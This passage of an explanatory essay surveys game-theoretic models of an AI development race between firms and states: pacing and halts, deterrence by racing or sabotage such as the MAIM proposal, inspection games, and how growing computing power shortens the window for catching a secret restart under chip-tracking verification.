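Rivals who can observe each other quickly but do not fully trust each other may do better to agree on who stops first than to set a common date. If each firm took a month to find out whether the other had stopped, stopping on the same day would be an equilibrium only if each were about 97 per cent sure that the other would stop. But one firm could safely agree to stop first even if it thought the other had only a 50 per cent chance of following.

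*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a firm that can publish a warning about the dangers of its technology. The warning helps outsiders protect themselves, but a rival may respond by rushing its own research. *Racing to Ruin* addresses a different problem, in which the news concerns only whether a firm has stopped.

### What the results depend on

In the model, news that a rival has stopped may arrive late, but it is always true. A real company could announce a halt and continue in secret, or close one laboratory and move the work to another. Evidence of a stop would then be less useful, both to a firm waiting for its rival to stop and to a firm that wants its own stop to be believed. The firms in the model also agree about the hazard, but a real rival that thought the hazard was small could have the same effect as a crazy type.

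If each extra racer added to the danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for the one still in it. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh conjectured that this could encourage the remaining firm to race for longer. In the August version, they proved that a ceiling still exists when stops are immediately visible, but the firms have to calculate it from the smaller hazard a lone racer would create.

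The result changes more if existing systems stay dangerous after development stops. Stopping then keeps the hazard from rising further but does not remove it. A firm at the ceiling compares α with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing, so it has no reason to stop if the hazard is severe but no longer growing.

For example, suppose the hazard grows by 0.1 each year, with r = 0.1 and α = 0.3. If the hazard has reached 0.1, the cost of going further is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, which is above α, so the firm stops. If it has reached 0.9, the cost is 0.1/1.0, or 0.1, which is below α, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects disaster has little future income to protect. A uniformly higher hazard pushes the ceiling further away here, whereas in the original model it always brings the ceiling closer.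 For a technology such as AI, where systems already in use might cause a catastrophe, a late halt could therefore be harder than an early one.

The backward induction also requires every stop to be final. If A can restart, B's decision to stop no longer guarantees that the danger is over. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer applies in that case, because threats to resume could keep both firms racing beyond it. But such threats could also make the firms better off. If a firm's rival would resume racing unless the firm stopped too, the firm has a reason to stop before the ceiling, perhaps even at the date that suits both. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again.

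## What keeps a halt in place when either side can restart

A company that stops training AI systems can usually start again, because it still has its staff and its chips. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which examines when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without government enforcement.

### Racing and pacing

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety, meaning the state of safety research or of the institutions that manage the danger, advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm's technology stays at or below the level of safety. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, which may grow with the gap.

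The firms can therefore avoid all risk without stopping completely, by advancing together at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. Firms that have already gone too far can pause until safety catches up, but the systems they have built remain dangerous while they wait.

Disasters and profits work as in the earlier model, with a firm's own progress raising its income at the rate α and its rival's progress lowering it at the rate β. A firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − g of progress per unit of time. If it alone speeds up, its income grows faster by (1 − g)α. If both speed up, each gains only (1 − g)(α − β). These two quantities are the cutoffs for the danger:

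| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real hazard, which may rise over time. It equals 1/R − (r − α + β), where R is the value of racing for ever from the safety line, as a multiple of current income, and r is the discount rate. The table covers equilibria in which each firm's choices depend only on the two firms' current positions, not on how they got there.

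Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a decade as the unit of time, these are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year. Let the discount rate be 30 per cent a year and the effective hazard 0.9, or 9 per cent a year. Measured in years of current income, pacing together is worth 1 / (0.30 − 0.05), or 4, and racing together is worth 1 / (0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or 3.45. Both firms prefer pacing together, but if one is sure to race, the other does best to race too, so the game resembles a stag hunt.

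When the risk of disaster from racing is 4 per cent a year, racing together is worth 4.17 to each firm, so neither wants to pace even if the other does. The chance of a disaster within ten years is then 33 per cent. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to others.

At 12 per cent a year, a race that both firms expect to last forever is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is slightly ahead does better by slowing to the safe pace for a while, even though its rival keeps racing and narrows the gap.

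The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* would have liked to stop when the hazard reached α − β, but they raced on until it reached α. In the new model, firms can keep to a safe pace as soon as both prefer it to racing. A firm that can restart is able to slow down earlier because doing so doesn't let its rival race on unopposed.

Faster progress in safety also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and with a constant hazard of 0.9 pacing is the only equilibrium left. In the example from Tan's model, better safety had the opposite effect, because it made deploying alone less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets cautious firms advance faster, so they give up less by being cautious. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is very close to 1.

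### Letting the rival catch up

When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, and then both firms pace. While the follower catches up, a leader on the safety line can wait by advancing at speed g. The follower's racing adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the leader's position.

A leader with a lead of one year's full-speed development would wait two years for its rival. At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, its choices are worth:

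| What happens | Value to the leader |
| --- | --- |
| The leader waits, then both pace | 3.70 |
| The leader races for ever | 3.45 |
| The leader waits, then both race | 3.40 |

A leader will therefore give up its whole lead for a safe future, but only if it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up.

Larger leads are more valuable and take longer to close. In this example, if the hazard is constant, a leader on the safety line is willing to wait only if its lead is no more than about 2.9 years. If the hazard is above 10 per cent a year, it waits however large its lead is.

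The firms may also be too far beyond the safety line to agree to a pause. With the same constant hazard of 9 per cent, two firms that are level in the race will pause together if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because they would lose growth during a long pause and still be exposed to the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the country that is ahead may not like them, because in this equilibrium the leader lets the follower catch up. Trump said in September that he wanted to keep America's lead. An agreement that froze the lead would need something more to stop the follower from breaking it, because a follower in this model gains by advancing and does not add to the danger until it catches up.

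### The threat to race for ever

Firms that remember the past can also use a "grim trigger", in which both pace unless one breaks the arrangement, after which both race for ever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to a joint race. The proof covers many kinds of profit function besides the one in the example.

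The threat is credible under that condition because racing is then a best reply to a rival that will race for ever. If the hazard were higher, the firm that was supposed to punish the breach would do better to slow down. So for the threat to work, the danger must be great enough to make a race unattractive but small enough that a firm would still join one. In the example, the hazard has to be between 5 and 10 per cent a year. (Above 10 per cent, firms can keep to a safe pace without this threat.)

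Even a credible punishment harms the firm that carries it out. At a risk of 9 per cent a year, if they race for ever, both firms face a 59 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. If the breach has given neither much of a lead, both would be better off ignoring it and returning to pacing. But a firm that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep to the arrangement. The grim trigger works only if each firm is convinced that the other would refuse to make peace, which is hard to believe when both have just been reminded of the danger.

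A milder response is for the injured firm to race only until it catches up, as the follower does in the pacing equilibrium. This removes the cheat's lead and adds no danger if the cheat stops to wait. But a cheat that has gone too far won't stop. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, a firm that had sprinted undetected for more than about ten months would prefer to keep racing.

Cooperation between firms does not always reduce risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is in the middle range, they can sometimes do better by taking turns racing beyond the safety line than by pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's turn because it expects to get its own.

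### When the newest models are hidden

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a deployment lag, L. A firm can break the arrangement and race for a time L before the rival notices. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps while both race.

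With time in decades and a constant hazard of 0.9, the breach is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

The first term covers the time before the rival reacts, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when L is about 0.61, or six years, so the threat of a race supports pacing if the lag is no longer than that. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits:

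| Hazard a year during a race | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3½ years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

When the danger is milder, a firm has less fear of the race that would follow if it broke the halt, so its rival must detect a breach sooner for the halt to hold. Racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how quickly a breach would be detected.

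The limits look generous because the example treats a decade as the unit of time. If faster progress brought the same changes in one year, a six-year limit would become seven months, a ten-month limit would become one month, and the hazard per year would be ten times as high. For AI, the shorter times seem more relevant.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, could work inside the companies and track that progress. But their model assumes that a system is harmless until its release. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, rivals would also learn from the evaluator's reports about a risk they were already running.

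### Sabotage as a punishment

Joining the race is a poor way to punish a rival for breaking the halt if the punisher would rather give way, as in chicken. In the earlier example of that game, a player whose rival breaks the halt gets −1.95 by racing and −1 by staying out.

The punisher also cannot always wait to see how a breach turns out. Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country can still retaliate after a first strike. The more destructive the retaliation would be, the more an attacker must stand to gain for a first strike to be worthwhile. In Tan's model, a state that lost the race to general intelligence could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it completely if the winner's AI was under control, and both states would already be ruined if it was not.

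But a player might be able to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds. Suppose sabotage restores the joint halt, worth 1, unless it starts a war as bad as the catastrophe, worth −10. If the chance of war is w, sabotage is worth 1 − 11w, which is better than the −1 from staying out as long as w is below 18 per cent. A player's threat to sabotage can therefore be credible even if its threat to race is not.

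In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy of this kind with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expected states to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, and argued that fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

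A state might begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It adds that a stable arrangement would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it.

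Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are currently vulnerable. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### Whether the threat would work

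Nuclear powers can see missiles coming, but a state could hide an AI project underground or spread it over many sites, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Even if the project were visible, a foreign government might not be able to tell how dangerous the system was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its main objection to the deterrence plan.

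Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. A state needs a credible threat to get inspections, but without inspections it can't see whether its rival has crossed a line, so its threat to respond isn't credible. It would instead have to threaten things it can already see, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or targets outside AI. That would be blackmail, which states tend to resist.

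*Red lines.* The proposal's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research without human help. MIRI thinks this red line comes too late, because such a fleet might produce superintelligence before anyone could respond. A company could also cross the line by "salami slicing", handing over a little more of its research to AI each month so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

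Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is sudden and obvious, unlike a gradual rise in the share of research done by machines, so the comparison doesn't solve the problem of salami slicing.

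Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if a saboteur corrupts the model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games one author had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down.

Even sabotage that always worked might not deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or waits for an attack.

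With the payoffs for the game of chicken, racing alone is worth 1.7 and a joint halt is worth 1. If sabotage only returns the cheat to the joint halt, the cheat loses nothing by trying and gains whenever the sabotage fails. If sabotage leaves the cheat k below the joint-halt payoff, it deters a breach when its chance of success is at least 0.7 / (0.7 + k). When k is 0.7, sabotage has to work at least half the time. A state can raise k by attacking more than the forbidden project, but that makes war more likely.

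Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not deter. It delays the project, and the threat of it forces a determined rival to spend money on protection instead of research. A rival that ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions. This reasonably defends sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it gives up some of the original claim. If a halt lasts only because each side keeps breaking the other's machines, the two sides do not both want to keep it.

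*Escalation.* An attacker knows in advance that the victim may strike back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that either country would attack the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

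The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as officials understand the stakes. This shift might make sabotage easier to justify, but deterrence depends on whether the other side would accept the justification or retaliate.

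Escalation may become more likely as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies became good at preventing covert sabotage and cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat states had left. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have to choose between war and doing nothing.

### Protecting the data centres, or exposing them

Some later proposals would make sabotage harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the United States more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience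 instead of threats of preventive war.

Resilience removes one way to punish a breach, but it may also make punishment less necessary. A player in a stag hunt needs less confidence that its rival will cooperate when defeat would do less harm, so a country that expected to survive a rival's success could accept a greater risk that the rival would break a halt.

Others still want to keep the option of attack. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called in September 2026 for the American government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physical) measures, according to Aliran's critical opinion piece *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026). The reported call was only to consider such measures, which is well short of adopting them.

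MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than the progress of research, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence, so its rivals would have time to act. But everyone would also lose some of the benefits of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at the institute, have drafted an international agreement that takes a similar approach. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with checks on compliance because the parties do not trust one another.

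Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a slowdown from the AI Futures Project, includes measures in case the agreement fails. It would let the United States and China keep building data centres, so if the agreement collapsed, they could use the extra computing power to race faster than before. The plan therefore calls for "mutually assured compute destruction". As *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. Neither could defend machines so close to its rival, but each could destroy its own before the rival seized them. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips, agreed in advance to reflect the balance of power before the deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions another option, in which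 each side would hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres.

This punishment avoids the main weakness of the grim trigger, because a breach would leave both sides less able to race. It also avoids bombing either country's home territory. But each government would have to build some of its most valuable equipment where its rival could easily reach it, which would be hard to accept for two countries that distrust each other. And a side with a hidden store of chips might gain by triggering the destruction itself.

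The plan's supporters do not expect the agreement to be very durable. One puts the chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years at about 50 per cent, equivalent to a steady risk of about 7 per cent a year. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates this as a bigger risk than a secret project overtaking the agreement, which it puts at around 20 per cent over the same period.

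## How quickly a secret restart must be caught

A threat to respond to a breakout is of little use if the breakout is discovered only after it has succeeded. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts the standard set by Paul Nitze, an American diplomat who negotiated over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s. He called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". By this standard, verification can miss small violations, but it must reveal a serious one while the other side can still prevent the cheater from benefiting.

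The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its estimates of this conversion time are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. They assume that the state has already built the facilities and tested the process. An advisory group proposed the first numerical goals for timely detection in 1977. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

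### Inspection games

An inspection game models an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. Melvin Dresher published an early one in 1962 and suggested applying it to a nuclear test ban. In his game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count the visits.

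*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) divides inspection games by the inspector's goal. In some, the inspector wants to discover a violation as early as possible. In others, the inspector must discover it before a critical time, after which discovery is no better than missing it.

How quickly inspectors catch a violation depends a lot on whether the violator can wait for them to leave before starting. Suppose they visit once during the year and again at the end, and never overlook a violation. If the violator has to choose its starting date in advance, inspectors who randomise the earlier visit optimally will catch the violation after 12/e months on average, or about 4.4. A violator that can wait does better. If the earlier visit comes after T months, a violation that starts on the first day lasts T months, and one that starts just after the visit lasts 12 − T. These add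 up to 12 months, so at least one of them averages six months or more however the inspectors randomise, and they do just as well by announcing a visit for the end of June. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies the version in which both sides can adapt as the year goes on.

When a violation must be discovered before a critical time, deterrence depends on the chance of doing so. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) treats inspections as a deterrent if the violator expects to gain less from cheating than from complying. Suppose a successful cheat gains G compared with complying, and one caught in time loses B. Inspections then deter if the chance of timely detection is at least G / (G + B). An inspector who can cover only one of two periods, and picks it at random, has a 50 per cent chance, which is enough only if B is at least as large as G.

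### What deterrence costs

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a halt in AI development between a leading country and a follower. The payoffs are:

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Halt** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Race** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. A country that breaks out successfully gets all the control, while a joint halt or a joint race splits it evenly. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 per cent in a joint halt, 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and halting subtracts 0.2. A joint halt is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, to the country that breaks out.

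This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring produces proof of a breakout at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If proof arrives within the response window, w, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. A cheat therefore expects

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw),

which is no better than the 2.5 from complying if

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w, or about 0.383 / w.

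With a window of 12 months, 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. At that rate the first proof takes 31 months on average, and the chance that it arrives within the window is only 32 per cent. The rule from inspection games gives the same figure, since a successful cheat gains 0.7 and a failed one loses 1.5, and 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) is 32 per cent. A shorter window doesn't change the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, but it gives the monitors less time to reach it.

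That seems surprisingly low, and it is enough to deter only a government that weighs the odds as Gan does. If a government cheated anyway, its breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring.

The countries would not pay for that much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m. A joint halt is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a joint race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Even if they bought that much on the first day, a breakout would still have a 51 per cent chance of success. If the window is shorter than 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, the halt cannot be supported, because the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost more than the countries gain by halting.

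### Why the window shrinks

Gan sets the window for catching a follower's secret restart equal to the time the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader, less any time the leader needs to restart. The follower begins six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but these run out as the gap closes.

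Both countries can keep installing more chips during a halt in research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, so a country's capacity for research doubles every year. A secret project that begins later in the halt starts from the same level of technology but advances faster.

| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the halt after paying for monitoring |
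| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A joint race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They can support the halt only until month 18.9, even though the leader's advantage has not changed since the first day. In Gan's model, a detection lag that was tolerable at the start can make the halt unsustainable a year later, whereas the longest deployment lag compatible with a safe arrangement stays constant in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

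Other assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can support the halt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

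The halt in the example is due to last 36 months. A cheat who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so halving the cost of monitoring is enough to keep the halt in place for as long as a breakout could succeed.

The last row needs more caution. In Gan's simulations, requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month halt by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of a joint halt to 2.6. The risks of a breakout and a joint race are left unchanged. But a country that has learned how to build safer systems would still know how after breaking out. If all three risks fell by a third, a breakout would be worth about 3.5 and a joint race about 1.4. The shortest workable window would then be 12.6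 months, which is longer than the follower's window even on the first day. This is the extreme case, but it shows that better safety could undermine a halt here, as it did in Tan's model.

### Closer rivals

If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and gets no help from the leader's ideas, its catch-up time d months into the halt is

12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12)).

The 0.293 represents the six months of progress that separate the two countries. By this formula, the follower would need 4.4 months to close that gap at the start of the halt. It needs less than six because it now has more computing power than the leader had when it covered the same ground. Deterring a breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the countries cannot support a halt at the original price. At half that price, the shortest workable window falls to 3.4 months and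 the halt can begin, but by this formula it lasts only about five months.

If two countries have equal technology, whichever cheats takes the lead at once. The time available to catch the cheating then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no halt is possible under the original assumptions. If it takes 12 months, the halt can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

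A gap between the countries can also work against a halt. If the leader would end up with 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from complying, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it is month 2.9. In practice, a longer lead would probably bring both a longer window and a larger share of control, but Gan does not model their combined effect.

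### Whether the other side would restart

A country that discovers a breakout has to want to respond. In the example, waiting is worth 0.6 and restarting is worth 1.0, so it restarts. In general, restarting is worthwhile if

(1 − p2)sZ > c + (p2 − p1)Y.

Here Z is the value of control, s is the share of it that a country wins in an open race, Y is the value of survival, and c is the extra cost of advancing instead of waiting. The risk of catastrophe is p1 when one country advances and p2 when both do. The left-hand side is the control the country can expect to win back, and the right-hand side is the cost and risk of doing so. With Gan's numbers, the left-hand side is 1.2 and the right-hand side is 0.8.

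The country would do better to wait if the risk in a joint race were above 53 per cent instead of 40, or if it valued survival at more than 3 instead of 1. At values between 3 and 8, it would still be tempted to break out itself, so the game would be chicken. No amount of monitoring would then deter a cheat who knew that nobody would respond.

This problem arises in Gan's simulations, where a race from the start of the halt carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. With that risk in the payoffs, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. By month 10.4, the window is too short. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the countries can support the halt for only about three days, or for 5.3 months if monitoring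 costs half as much.

Past agreements give some reason to doubt that governments would respond promptly. A paper for Deep Cuts, a commission of arms control experts, calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) includes timely remedies in its test for effective verification. If governments spend two months arguing over ambiguous evidence, the window shrinks by two months, and in Gan's example the halt ends eight months earlier.

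### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. The more general result, that growing computing power shortens the window, holds whatever those values are, but whether a shorter window matters depends on them.

How quickly a secret restart is caught matters in Gan's example partly because the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone breakout carried a risk of at least 34 per cent instead of 20, it would be worth no more than a joint halt, and the game would be a stag hunt. The countries would then not need monitoring to remove the temptation to cheat, though they might still want some for reassurance.

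Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. In the simulation, however, the leader can recover from being overtaken. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower overtakes it but then has no one to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it brings a military advantage.

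The leader could cheat too. Gan's main example keeps the leader's window at 12 months throughout, but the leader's computing power also grows. If its breakout becomes decisive after a fixed amount of progress, equal to what the leader could make in 12 months at the start, its window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the halt ends at month 12.4.

All findings in the model are true, so neither country restarts because of a false alarm. Schelling's work on warning systems suggests that this leaves out a serious danger, since faster monitoring may also make more mistakes. Gan also considers only one round of decisions, although regular renewals might make cheating less attractive, as in other repeated games.

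Finally, both countries racing remains an equilibrium however much monitoring they buy, as long as the amount is finite. With the minimum monitoring that deters cheating, a country gains nothing by cheating if it is certain that its rival is complying, but does better to race if it has any doubt. Extra monitoring reduces how confident it must be for complying to be worthwhile. If both countries bought the most monitoring they would accept at the start of the halt, each would have to be only 36 per cent sure that the other was complying, but they would have spent everything they gained by agreeing. A year later, with the same amount of monitoring, the follower would have to be 60 per cent sure.

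### The length of a halt and the supply of chips

A promise to detect any breakout within a year may be adequate when an agreement begins. A year later, a follower in Gan's example can catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who find its secret project after ten months have met the agreed standard but are too late. Negotiators could tighten the standard each year, or agree to a shorter halt and renew it only if monitoring has become cheaper or faster.

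They could also limit the growth of computing power, which shortens the time available to catch a secret restart. Restricting only the follower would have a modest effect. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, whereas halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach it raises it to 14.9. Better security at the leader's laboratories may therefore add more time than export controls on chips, though Gan does not compare the costs. A limit on both countries would also be easier for the follower to accept than a limit on it alone.

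The case for such a limit is stronger in a long halt. Plan A envisages a five-year pause during which new data centres are still built. If computing power doubled every six months throughout, a follower with as much as the leader could close a six-month gap in about five days.

That figure assumes that the follower could devote its usual share of computing power to a secret project. If inspectors kept track of most of its chips, it would have far less available. Consider a project that starts with 1 per cent of the leader's computing power and whose hidden supply doubles every six months. By the same formula, it would need almost 24 months to catch up if it began at the start of the halt, and about nine and a half months if it began two years later. If the supply could not grow, the project would need more than four years whenever it began.

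## What inspectors can check and what inspection gives away

How quickly a secret project can catch up depends on how many chips it can hide. Inspectors therefore have to find out where a country's advanced chips are and what they are running. They also need some assurance that research has not moved to hardware they don't know about or to small teams that need little hardware.

Two proposals describe how inspection might work. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for MIRI would enforce limits on training by tracking chips and checking how they are used, while leaving people free to use today's AI applications. The other proposal, Plan A, comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries pause in 2035, when AI has reached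 the level of top human experts. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

### Finding the chips

Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Inspectors could compare the number of chips made with the number they found to see whether any were missing, but they could not learn from the count what the chips were being used for. Counting needs no new technology, but governments would have to work out where the chips sold in past years ended up.

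An unsigned summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), says the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. If one secret project got all the rest, it would resemble the small hidden project in the previous section, which took far longer to catch up when its chip supply could not grow. So the count can miss some chips, as long as inspectors watch the factories closely enough to stop the hidden supply from growing.

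Chips could also report their own location. In May 2025 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills to require this of export-controlled chips, according to Fudan University. The bills were meant to stop smuggling, but the same mechanism could help inspectors notice that a chip had moved or stopped reporting.

States can already watch for large data centres without anyone's permission, using satellites, spies and information about electricity supply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, says these methods reveal in broad terms what a rival is investing in computing and power. But a data centre that is answering customers' questions looks much like one that is training a new model.

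Small sites are also harder to spot. One of Harack and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions is that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a government could replace one enormous cluster with 50 modest ones.

### Finding out what the chips are running

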